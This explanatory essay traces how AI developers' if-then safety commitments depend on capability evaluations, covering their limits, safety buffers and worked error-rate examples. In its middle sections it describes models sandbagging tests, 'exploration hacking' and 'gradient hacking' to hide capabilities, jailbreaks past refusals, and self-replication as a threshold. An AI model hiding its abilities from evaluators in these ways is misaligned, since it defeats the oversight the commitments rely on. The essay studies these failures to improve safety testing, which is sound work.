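# How if-then AI safety commitments came to depend on the quality of capability evaluations

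## What an if-then safety commitment is and where testing enters it

An if-then commitment is a promise that if an AI model has a specified dangerous capability, its developer will delay release or further development until specified safeguards are in place. AI companies began publishing these commitments in September 2023. Anthropic called its document a responsible scaling policy (RSP), and other companies chose other names. The commitments cover catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The first ones were voluntary, but regulators can impose commitments of the same form.

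Holden Karnofsky worked through one such commitment in detail in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He was not a neutral observer, because in 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, develop the idea and argue for it publicly. His example is a model that could advise a novice on building a weapon of mass destruction.

Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and very few of those want to. The worry is that a widely available model with the same knowledge could act as an expert adviser to anyone who did want to. Karnofsky therefore sets the threshold, which he calls a tripwire, at the ability to advise a malicious person so well that this person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In footnotes, he describes the person as having a college education, perhaps $50,000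 and six months, and no deep experience in the field, and says a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, but offers the trillions of dollars lost to Covid-19 as a comparison.

Past that threshold, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to get hold of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The first safeguard is needed because companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often get around the refusals with "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its rules. The second is needed because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away.

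A developer that does not have the safeguards ready should not deploy the model or even store it. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs, because a company that waits until the model is finished will already have a model it promised not to store.

The remaining part is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. The developer uses it to judge whether the model has reached the threshold.

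### Karnofsky's ladder of tests

Nobody can run a direct test of whether a model has crossed the threshold, because it would mean making and releasing weapons. Researchers would recruit determined, reasonably talented people without relevant expertise, give them basic equipment and the model, and tell them to produce and release a particular weapon. A control group would get the same equipment, search engines and textbooks, but no model. If the first group often succeeded and the second did not, the model would be over the threshold. Karnofsky describes this experiment because it defines what every practical test is meant to estimate.

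In a laboratory approximation, human participants attempt tasks that resemble the hardest parts of the real work but use harmless material that poses similar difficulties. These are proxy tasks, which are safer, cheaper or easier tasks that testers use in place of the dangerous ones. Such a study is still expensive and takes months, and in 2024 it was not the main way that developers tested.

In Karnofsky's next test, a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises one group of participants over chat, while another group works without help. The test doesn't directly measure any existing model, but it shows where novices get stuck and when advice makes a difference. Researchers can turn the transcripts into quick automated questions, such as asking a model to work out what has gone wrong from a participant's photograph of a project. The experiment also tests whether an expert's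 advice over chat gets novices much further. If it doesn't, there is less reason to fear a model that imitates an expert.

The simplest tests are question sets in chemistry and biology, which are strictly easier than the task of concern. A model that does worse on them than a person working without a language model is unlikely to replace an expert adviser. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model could do so, because answering exam questions is far easier than guiding an amateur through months of practical work.

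Most tests in use in 2024 were on this lowest rung. Karnofsky relies on the companies' own reports for evidence. For Gemini 1.5, Google used multiple-choice questions on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, along with open-ended prompts whose answers experts rated. Anthropic gave Claude 3 sets of technical questions and also ran a small trial comparing people who had the model with people who had only internet search. The trial came closer to the upper rungs, but its participants were also answering questions. Anthropic found what it believed was a minor gain in accuracy. It had set its pass marks low so that, if the model passed, staff would consult experts and read the transcripts closely before anyone concluded that the model was dangerous.

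Cost is the obvious reason to use simpler tests, and frequent testing adds to it. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and also every three months. A laboratory study with recruited volunteers is hard to fit into that schedule. Anthropic's answer was to test in stages, starting with a simple multiple-choice test and running a more thorough one only if the model did well.

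The other reason was that easy tests were enough while models kept failing them. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) pointed out that they would stop being enough once models passed them, because a pass is neither reassuring nor a clear sign of danger. He proposed that developers also prepare "limit evals", the hardest practical tests. In one of these, a model would have to guide an amateur through every step of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon.

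Models have since reached that stage. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024, updated December 2025) quotes OpenAI's judgement that models like its deep research system, before safeguards, were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which regularly grades AI companies, reports that by mid-2026 models had crossed thresholds that the companies considered too serious for unrestricted release.

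A test measures what the testers manage to get out of the model. A model that fails with one prompt may succeed with a different prompt, extra tools, or further training. Finding its best performance is called elicitation. Without it, Anthropic noted, a model that has learned to refuse dangerous questions may also refuse the test questions, and the testers then record a miss, meaning that they fail to detect a dangerous capability the model has. Anthropic's policy therefore counted anything the model could do after further work that cost less than 1 percent as much as its training. OpenAI similarly committed to testing versions of its models that it had trained specifically for the misuse in question.

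The opposite mistake is a false alarm. A model may have seen the test questions, or similar ones, during training and reproduce answers that it could not adapt to a new problem. Test designers try to keep their tasks and solutions off the public web for this reason.

### How the commitments spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general form in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* in September 2023. It listed five components. The first four, limits, protections, evaluation and response, match the parts of Karnofsky's example. The fifth is accountability, which gives outsiders ways to check that the company does what it promised. METR offered the policies as a first step that companies could take on their own and as practice for regulation based on tests, but it did not expect voluntary promises to contain the risk.

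Anthropic's policy had taken effect a few days earlier, on 19 September. ARC Evals had helped write it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* recounts. Anthropic arranged its commitments in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2 and defined ASL-3 in advance.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk. OpenAI would deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, out by mid-2024, called its thresholds "critical capability levels". As Karnofsky noted, it was less specific than the other two about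 what the company would do when a model reached a threshold. Google DeepMind listed possible safeguards but did not yet assign them to particular thresholds, and would choose them case by case.

If-then commitments spread well beyond these three companies in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, had agreed to a common set of promises. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep its risks below those thresholds.

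The signatories also agreed to assess whether a model has breached their thresholds and to monitor how close it is to doing so. Monitoring is more demanding, because a test that returns only yes or no can't show how close a model is to a threshold. Each company could define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, on one condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

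Twelve companies have published policies of this general kind, according to both METR's December 2025 edition and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, March 2026). They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Not all of them made if-then commitments in the strict sense. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the policies, and a stated intention to elicit a model's full capabilities in seven. Magic and xAI set thresholds but did not state this intention, and METR also singles out these two for relying heavily on numerical benchmark scores.

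The Future of Life Institute, with evidence up to June 2026, found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and it urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Zhipu and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments. Since 2024, California, New York and the European Union have built legal requirements on these frameworks. Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026 and dropped its commitment to pause.

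### The part that refers to a particular model

A company can write most of an if-then commitment before the model it covers exists. Before Anthropic had an ASL-3 model, it described the dangers such a model would pose, the security it would need and the circumstances in which training would stop. To apply any of this to a new model, Anthropic had to find out what that model could do.

Anthropic's first policy shows this dependence. When a model reached the trigger level in an evaluation, Anthropic would check whether the security measures for the next safety level were ready. If they were, it would activate them and continue training. If not, it would pause and investigate whether the test had been too cautious, and create new tests if so. If the model was close to the next level, Anthropic would wait until the safeguards were ready. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic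 would lock down the weights at once, and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic would also stop offering a model to new customers if it was already on sale and turned out to be able to pass the tests after all.

Each of these steps begins with a test result. If the model scores below the trigger level, training continues and the existing safeguards stay unchanged, even if the model's actual capabilities are above that level.

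The same policy contained other measurements, but none could replace the capability tests. Effective compute determined when Anthropic would run a test but did not affect the result. Red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model despite its safeguards, came later and tested those safeguards. Anthropic also promised to forecast each new model's capabilities internally, but said these forecasts were not binding. OpenAI went further by committing to tighten security if it forecast "high" risk. But such forecasts presumably start from earlier models' test results.

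How much evaluators have to decide depends on how the company words the threshold. For one of its two ASL-3 dangers, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, Anthropic listed specific tasks and set the threshold at a 50 percent success rate, so the test itself defined the threshold. For misuse, including biological weapons, it set the threshold at a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. That definition didn't include a list of tasks, so the test's designers had to decide what a model must do to reach it.

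## The argument that a threshold is only as reliable as its test

Supporters and critics of if-then commitments have both concluded that a threshold can be no more reliable than its test. The argument runs as follows.

1. An if-then commitment requires stronger safeguards only for models that have reached the threshold.
2. Developers cannot observe directly whether a model has reached it, so they infer this from capability evaluations.
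3. Capability evaluations sometimes miss a dangerous capability and sometimes raise a false alarm.
4. Nothing else corrects a wrong result before the developer acts on it.
5. Therefore the commitment fails whenever the test does. A miss leaves a dangerous model without the required safeguards, and a false alarm imposes them on a harmless one.

It is easy to slide from here to a stronger claim, that a commitment inherits every weakness of its test.

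An if-then commitment is conditional because its safeguards apply only past the threshold. Developers have to infer whether a model has the dangerous capability, because nobody can safely test for it directly. There is plenty of evidence that tests go wrong. The claim that nothing else corrects their errors is weaker, because developers can take precautions that no test result called for.

### What the policies' authors conceded

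The people who designed the policies knew about this dependence from the start. In September 2023 METR presented the policies as acceptable both to people who thought AI could be extremely dangerous and to people who thought it was too early to worry. Development would stop where dangerous capabilities appeared and continue where they did not, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!" If an evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the first group loses the protection METR offered them. A false alarm subjects the second group to restrictions for a danger that has not arrived.

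METR raised the problem again when it listed the policies' downsides. It wanted tests that reliably detect early signs of danger without constant false alarms, but said it was "not assured" that anyone could build them because the science was so new. It still considered the policies a clear improvement on having none.

METR was just as cautious about its own tests. When METR (2024) published a protocol for running them, it warned that evaluators could easily get a misleading result if they didn't deliberately try to elicit a model's capabilities. Even after some effort, METR said, it was unclear whether different circumstances would bring out much stronger capabilities. It intended the protocol only as a conservative early warning.

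Karnofsky went further in his Carnegie Endowment paper, conceding that it will probably never be possible to rule out fully that a model has a threshold capability. A test may not reflect what the model can really do. New techniques may also add capabilities to a finished model over the following years, so even with better testing, a result that is accurate on the day of release can be wrong about the same weights a year later. Karnofsky accepted that people who think the risks are huge and imminent would probably never find the framework conservative enough.

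By February 2026 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic and had led the rewriting of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he looked back at METR's advice for companies that continued past a threshold because their competitors had. METR had told such companies to say plainly that their models now posed immediate catastrophic risks. Karnofsky listed likely mistakes in this advice, including an overestimate of how much capability evaluations would reveal about risk.

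### When a test result deserves trust

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped draft the company's first policy, tried to state exactly when a test can be trusted. *When can we trust model evaluations?* separates capability evaluations, which measure whether a model could do a task if it tried, from alignment evaluations, which measure whether it would try. In a later post, *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023), he called knowing when to trust evaluations extremely important for any policy that lets a company train larger models only if test results permit it.

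The simplest capability evaluation gives a model a set of tasks without training it on them first. The result is trustworthy only if the model isn't gaming the test. A model that recognises a test could give wrong answers on purpose, and the procedure would not penalise it. Hubinger expected these tests to become unreliable for more advanced models and advised against basing regulation on them.

Evaluators can do better by training the model on the task before they test it. One way is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when it succeeds, so it suits tasks that people can grade but can't demonstrate. This training should remove deliberate failure unless the model never tries the action that would succeed, because then there is nothing to reward and the capability stays hidden. Hubinger calls this "exploration hacking". Evaluators can counter it by adding human demonstrations, but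 they often choose reinforcement learning because good demonstrations don't exist. Hubinger suggests starting with weak demonstrations and using rewards to improve on them.

The method Hubinger trusted most trains the model on worked examples from the same pool as the test. To test for knowledge of biological weapons, evaluators would write a set of multiple-choice questions, split it at random, train the model on one part and test it on the other. A model could then hide its knowledge only by interfering with how training changes it, which he called "gradient hacking". That seems to require detailed knowledge of how training acts on the model, and he thought developers could probably trust such tests until models were well beyond human ability.

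In October he concluded that developers could make capability evaluations reliable with this kind of training and careful engineering. He didn't think the same of alignment evaluations. Training a model on a task shows what it can learn to do but gives little evidence of what it would do by default.

Hubinger was mostly concerned with models that deliberately resist a test. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a 2025 reply from the AI safety group Redwood Research, raises concerns about "more boring failures". A model might perform better with inhuman strategies than by imitating human demonstrations, or it might need more examples than the evaluators have.

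Even when the training works, it makes the test a more accurate measure of only the proxy task. If a model trains on half of Hubinger's biology questions and still fails the other half, it probably lacks the knowledge they cover. But a high score is weak evidence that the model could replace an expert adviser.

### Why failure proves less than success

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still succeed under different conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can therefore establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have seen its best performance.

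One example is CyberSecEval 2, a set of tasks in finding and exploiting software flaws. In the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and procedures, and the model exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. If a company had set a threshold at half of these flaws, GPT-4 Turbo would have gone from far below it to well above it without any change to its weights.

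For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept a less demanding standard, under which evaluators have to find only what an attacker could get a model to do, not everything it can do. Evaluators therefore need to be better at elicitation than attackers. They have some advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and permission to train it further. But they keep those advantages only while the weights are secure, because an attacker who steals the weights can also remove the safety training and train the model further. A company can thus reason in a circle, clearing a model partly because attackers don't have the weights and then treating the clearance as a reason not to strengthen the security that protects the weights.

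Barnett and Thiergart find two assumptions behind many arguments that a model is safe. One is that a model that shows no sign of a capability in testing probably can't use it to cause harm. The other is that evaluators will see weaker forms of a capability before the dangerous form appears. In an earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (2024), they proposed that developers state and defend such assumptions openly, because safety arguments depend heavily on them and perhaps nobody has examined them properly.

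Later reviews suggest that the problem persists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says that current methods do not reliably identify dangerous capabilities before deployment, although companies and governments partly rely on these methods for major release decisions. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* said that it was still difficult to predict worst-case risks using laboratory tests.

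### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a test detects a dangerous capability in 80 percent of the models that have it and wrongly reports it in 5 percent of the models that lack it. A commitment that relies on this test would fail to trigger for 20 percent of the models with the capability and would trigger unnecessarily for 5 percent of those without it.

If 100 of 1,000 new models have the capability, the test flags 80 of them and misses 20. It also flags 45 of the 900 harmless models and clears the other 855. Of the 875 models it clears, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.3 percent. If 500 of the 1,000 models have the capability, the same test misses 100 of them and clears 475 harmless models, so 100 of the 575 cleared models are dangerous, or about 17 percent.

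In general, if a share *p* of models has the capability, the test misses a share *m* of those, and it raises a false alarm for a share *f* of the rest, then the dangerous share of cleared models is

*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)).

| Share of new models with the capability | Share of cleared models that have it | Share of flagged models that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 86% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 36% |
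| 50% | 17% | 6% |
| 80% | 46% | 2% |

The test is equally accurate in every row. A clear result always cuts the odds of danger to about a fifth of their previous level (0.2 divided by 0.95), so the remaining odds are higher when the starting odds were higher. While models were far from a threshold, even a mediocre test could support a confident statement that a new model was safe, but the same result from the same test gives less assurance as models get closer to the threshold.

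When the capability is rare, by contrast, most alarms are false, so a company that starts testing early may learn to distrust its test before the real alarms come.

The miss rate also limits what safeguards can achieve. In this example, 20 percent of dangerous models never receive the required safeguards. If the safeguards prevent 90 percent of the harm from a model that has them, the commitment as a whole prevents 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9). Safeguards that prevented 99 percent would raise that to 79 percent, and perfect safeguards would raise it to 80 percent. With the original safeguards, a test that caught 95 percent of dangerous models would raise the total from 72 to about 86 percent.

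A developer can reduce misses by making the test easier to trigger. Suppose it then catches 95 percent of dangerous models but also flags 30 percent of harmless ones, which get safeguards they don't need. If half of all models are dangerous, the dangerous share of cleared models falls from 17 percent to about 7. Unless the test itself improves, meeting one of METR's two demands makes the other harder to meet.

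A single miss rate is a simplification, since a test is presumably more likely to miss a model just over the threshold than one far beyond it. More importantly, developers don't know their tests' miss rates. To measure one, they would need a collection of models that they already knew had the capability.

### From weak tests to failed commitments

Tests go wrong in several ways, and each has its own effect on the commitment.

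| Weakness in testing | Effect on the result | Failure in the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | The model does worse in the test than it can do in use, so the test misses the capability. | The old safeguards stay, and users who try harder than the evaluators find the capability. |
| Poor proxy tasks | The result describes a different ability from the one in the threshold. The error can go either way. | The safeguards come too late, or come for a model that doesn't need them. |
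| Infrequent tests | The model crosses the threshold between two tests. | The developer keeps training, storing or selling the model under the old safeguards until the next test. |
| Studies slower than model releases | The best evidence comes after the decision and may describe an older model. | The developer relies on weaker tests, or holds the model back while it waits. |
| Memorised answers | The score exaggerates how well the model handles new problems, which can cause a false alarm. | The company pays for safeguards or pauses without need, and may distrust the next alarm. |
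| No stated uncertainty | A borderline result looks the same as a decisive one. | The company can't tell how much margin to leave, and outsiders can't tell how often the commitment will fail. |

Elicitation also affects when tests are needed. Barnett and Thiergart describe how a dangerous capability could emerge sooner than the developer expected, before the next scheduled test. They note that this can happen without more training computation, through better algorithms or better techniques for using a finished model. Project Naptime's tools improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance in this second way. A test schedule based on training runs would miss such a change.

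Proxy tasks can also leave out the setting in which people use a model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a test may omit the tools, permissions and other components of a deployed system. Control can then weaken even if the model becomes no more capable, because nobody tested the safeguards in the setup that people use. Multiple-choice tests, by contrast, tend to overstate capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models can find the right answers through shortcuts, which inflates their scores.

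Anthropic's experience shows how slow the better studies are. The company adopted stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its new model was low. It also ran what Karnofsky calls a well-resourced randomised trial. More than nine months later, in February 2026, he still described the results as forthcoming. A company that had waited for the results would by then have been well behind its competitors, because leading models improve from month to month.

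Uncertainty about a test result matters most when the result is expensive to act on. Apollo Research's *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’* (2024) makes this point about decisions not to deploy a model, which can cost a company a lot of money. A company facing that cost will reasonably want to know how often the test is wrong. Systems in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability standards, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that computer scientists cannot yet give robust assurances of that kind for AI.

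### Which weaknesses a commitment escapes

Some weaknesses in a test do not weaken the commitment that relies on it, because the commitment depends only on which side of the threshold a model is on. An error that leaves the model on the correct side changes nothing. Suppose the threshold is a 50 percent success rate and a model could reach 30 percent with good elicitation. If careless prompting lowers its score to 10 percent, the evaluators have made a large error, but the developer still makes the right decision.

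When a test overstates a model's dangerous capabilities, the error harms the company's finances more than it harms safety. The company adds security and misuse filters that a harmless model didn't need, and the filters block some customers' legitimate requests. The financial loss depends on what the commitment requires. Extra filters are a nuisance, but a pause can be ruinous, and a company that had planned to publish a model's weights might have to cancel the release.

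False alarms can also harm safety, though less directly than a miss, which immediately leaves a dangerous model without its safeguards. Karnofsky argues that burdensome requirements with small safety gains take safety staff away from more important work and encourage people to meet the letter of a rule rather than its purpose. They can also turn people against safety policies in general. Williams and Freund note that if reaching a threshold brings heavy burdens, a company has an incentive not to declare that it has reached it.

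A company can lower the risk of missing a dangerous model by using several triggers. Suppose it uses two tests like the one in the example and adopts the safeguards if either raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, both tests miss a dangerous model only 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), while the rate of false alarms rises from 5 percent to just under 10. Adding a mediocre second test would then help more than greatly improving the first.

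Independent errors are hard to get, however. If the evaluators don't know how to elicit the abilities of 10 in every 100 dangerous models, which is half of those the first test misses, every test they run will miss those 10. The two tests together would then miss about 11 percent of dangerous models, nearly three times as many as if their errors were independent. Running more tests with the same team and methods would hardly help.

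Hubinger suggested a different way for tests to support one another. He expected most dangerous capabilities to be highly correlated, so that measuring any of them should be enough, and said developers could check this directly. If he is right, a hacking test could indicate danger in biology even when the biology test is poor. But a model that hides or underuses its abilities in one test may well do so in others, so several tests could miss the danger at once.

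A trigger that isn't a capability test would miss different things. Some regulators base requirements on the amount of computation used to train a model, which doesn't depend on eliciting the model's capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that developers can now improve a model by having it do more computation while it answers, which a threshold on training computation doesn't capture.

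A company can adopt safeguards before a test shows that its model is dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic and several other developers strengthened their safeguards because their models had triggered early warnings or because they could not rule out that further tests would show a threshold had been crossed. In effect, they went from applying safeguards if a model is shown to be dangerous to applying them unless it is shown not to be. Under this rule, an inconclusive test no longer leaves a dangerous model without stronger safeguards, but a convincing test result that wrongly clears the model still can.

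Companies can go further and adopt some safeguards unconditionally. Karnofsky points out that many threats call for the same safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, so a company can justify them without knowing which capability will arrive first. They may also help against a danger that nobody thought to test for. He also credits Anthropic's policy with pushing staff to make its models much harder to jailbreak. He thinks most of that push came from a public goal that the leadership supported, which gives people a reason to work on safeguards regardless of the latest test result.

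Some protection lies outside the AI company's control. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen is less dangerous if suppliers refuse to sell the materials. Karnofsky mentions restrictions on DNA synthesis, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends treating all such measures as layers, each with holes that the others may cover. These layers make catastrophe less likely when an evaluation misses a capability, because several safeguards would have to fail at once. The commitment has still failed, however, because the missed capability didn't trigger the safeguards the company had promised.

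A capability that a test misses undermines a commitment only when the model is close enough to the threshold for the error to change the result, no other trigger catches the model, and the safeguards aren't already in place. The damage also depends on whether the developer can correct the mistake. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards when someone discovers the missed capability. If it has published the weights, nobody can recall them, and attackers can train the model further, just as the evaluators could. Tests of such a model can therefore change what the developer does only if they happen before publication.

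## The case for setting alarms below the threshold

A test that understates a model's abilities leads to a wrong decision only when the model is close to the threshold. Developers can guard against this error by acting early, while the test shows the model still approaching the threshold. The gap between the level that triggers action and the threshold is the margin, which several companies call a safety buffer. Early-warning evaluations are tests designed to trigger inside that margin.

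Suppose a test measures a model's ability at half its true level, on some agreed scale. If the alarm is set at the threshold, it goes off only when the model's true ability is twice the threshold. If it is set at a third of the threshold, it goes off when true ability is two thirds of the threshold, which is still early enough. The developer doesn't need to know how far the test underestimates ability, as long as it is by no more than a factor of three.

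Even if the tests are good, a margin is useful because a model can cross a threshold between two of them. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic pointed out that companies train models in discrete sizes, that testing a model during training takes effort, and that serious tests may be slow because they probably require fine-tuning (further training on particular tasks). A late alarm is also usually worse than an early one, since nobody can recall stolen or published weights.

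### Two ways to build a margin

A developer can set an early alarm by lowering the trigger on the same test. For example, if a 50 percent success rate marks the threshold, the developer might act at 20 percent. This only works if the test gives graded results. METR designed its 2024 protocol to produce a continuous score partly so that developers could express a buffer in the same units.

The other way is to test models on an easier task that any model with the dangerous capability could do. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers that are behind the leading companies, sets two conditions for treating failure on such a task as strong evidence. The task must be a prerequisite, so that a model unable to do it very likely lacks the dangerous capability. The model must also fail robustly, even after the kind of effort a malicious actor with the full weights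 and code might make.

Anthropic later took this approach to automated AI research. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set one threshold at the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic would conclude that a model lacked this ability if it could not yet complete a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. The margin was how much harder the job was than those tasks.

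Lowering the pass mark doesn't help if the test contains the wrong kind of task. Using an easier task makes it hard to measure how far below the threshold the alarm is set. Models will also pass an easier task sooner, leaving a period in which the result shows neither that they are safe nor that they are dangerous.

Under the pre-frontier template, the developer publishes two scores for a benchmark, so that outsiders can see the margin between them. The first is the score below which the developer is confident that a model hasn't reached the threshold, and the second is the score it would expect from a model that has. METR left the trigger scores blank but listed reference results. On a multiple-choice test about biology protocols, human experts scored 79 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 57.4 percent and its later o1-preview 73.1 percent. GPT-4o would have stayed below a trigger set at 60 percent,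 while o1-preview would have crossed it with a score only about 6 points below the experts'.

### Anthropic's 2023 protocol

Anthropic's first policy combined both methods. Part of its caution was already in the definition of ASL-3, which took into account what a model could do after further work costing less than 1 percent of the cost of training. This work meant the best elicitation techniques Anthropic knew of at the time, including fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and scaffolding (software that lets a model take a series of actions). The definition also applied to a model that was dangerous at any stage of training, even if later safety training would make it refuse. Anthropic was concerned that someone could steal the weights and do the extra work.

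For autonomy, Anthropic listed five example tasks as placeholders. They were simpler precursors to the danger of a model copying itself and surviving in the world, and each was meant to take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a program that spread across poorly protected machines on a test network, and in another, add a feature to an open-source web framework. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a model with a 10 percent success rate could easily improve. The alarm went off if the model passed at least half the tasks.

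That is a low trigger, but chance still affects the result. If the tries are independent, a model with a true success rate of 10 percent passes a task with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. With five equally hard tasks, the alarm requires passing three, and this model would set it off about 77 percent of the time. The test would miss nearly a quarter of models at this level, which Anthropic thought was easy to improve. A model with a 5 percent success rate would set off the alarm 32 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent rate almost always would.

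It is also unclear where the autonomy threshold was. In the body of the policy, Anthropic defined the ASL-3 level of autonomy as a 50 percent success rate on these tasks, but in the appendix it called the same 50 percent a conservative figure that provided the safety buffer. If 50 percent was the threshold, the trigger was not below it, and if it was only the trigger, Anthropic didn't specify the higher threshold. In *Responsible Scaling*, a review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) similarly complained that this pass mark was difficult to translate into a level of risk to society.

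The evaluation protocol defined the margin in effective compute. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, which was larger than the fourfold testing interval described earlier so that training could continue safely during the tests.

If the trigger is set at 1 and the threshold at 6 on a scale of effective compute, a model that scores just under 1 passes the test, and Anthropic continues to train it. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold to just under 4, about two thirds of the threshold. A further increase of about 1.5 times would take it to 6.

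If the developer tests after every *r*-fold increase and has a buffer of *B*, a model can reach *r*/*B* of the threshold before the next test, which leaves a factor of *B*/*r* for everything else.

| Testing interval | Buffer | Highest position at the next test | Factor left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 6x | 33% of the threshold | 3 |
| 4x | 6x | 67% | 1.5 |
| 6x | 6x | 100% | 1 |
| 4x | 20x | 20% | 5 |

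Halving the interval between tests helps as much as doubling the buffer, without making the alarm go off at a lower level of capability. But the developer has to test twice as often. The interval is measured on a logarithmic scale, so half of a fourfold step is a twofold step.

### What the remaining factor has to cover

Growth between tests is the only part of the margin a developer can set in advance. The remaining factor of 1.5 has to cover three other things.

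A finished model can improve when someone finds a better way to use it. The test may also have understated the model's ability because of weak elicitation, poor tasks or bad luck. Finally, the company needs time to build the safeguards and may continue training in the meantime.

All of these are ratios of effective compute, so they multiply. To keep a model below the threshold in the worst case, the buffer must satisfy

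*B* ≥ *r* × *g* × *u* × *w*,

where *g* is the later gain from elicitation, *u* is the factor by which the test understates the model, and *w* is growth while the company prepares its safeguards. Take some invented but modest figures. If the test understates the model by a factor of 1.25 and new techniques later add a factor of 1.5, then a fourfold interval needs a buffer of 7.5. Under the 2023 protocol, that model would be 25 percent past the threshold in effective compute, without any single large mistake.

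Building safeguards can use up a margin quickly. Suppose a company's effective compute grows tenfold a year, another invented figure. A sixfold buffer is then about nine months of progress, but the remaining factor of 1.5 is only about two months. Anthropic's 2023 policy did not depend on finishing the safeguards in that time, because the company promised to pause until they were ready, which makes *w* equal to 1. A company that doesn't intend to pause has to build its safeguards before the margin runs out.

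METR recommended adjusting a model's score for the step that the developer plans to take next, so not every decision calls for the full product. Before a larger training run, the developer should ask what the bigger model could do, because it will have to store that model's weights. Before publishing weights, it should ask what other people could add with further fine-tuning. Later elicitation matters a great deal for published weights, since outsiders can keep working with them for years, while growth in training compute hardly matters.

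### How much a finished model can improve

Three months after Anthropic published its policy, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) tried to measure later gains in units comparable with the buffer. For published techniques that improve a model after its initial training, it estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, and called this the compute-equivalent gain. If a technique makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times the compute, its gain is 5.

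Most of the techniques studied had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. Another technique had a model generate 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a second model pick the best, for a gain above 26. The fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the compute used in the original training, although some techniques greatly increased the compute needed to run the model.

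A gain of 5 looks alarming when only a factor of 1.5 remains before the threshold. A model just under Anthropic's trigger could grow fourfold and then gain another factor of 5, reaching 20 on a scale where the threshold is 6. Containing that gain would require a 20-fold buffer or a test after every 1.2-fold increase in compute.

The comparison overstates the problem, because Anthropic's definition already included cheap techniques known to the company. If testers had used tools and answer selection properly, the score would include those gains and the margin wouldn't have to cover them again. The margin still had to cover techniques that nobody had invented yet and known ones that testers applied badly. Testing every three months was meant to limit how long such improvements could accumulate.

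The estimates are also rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single figure. Many of their numbers are lower bounds, so the true gains could be larger. But each gain applies to particular benchmarks, whereas extra training usually improves performance broadly. They also didn't know how large the gain from combining several techniques would be.

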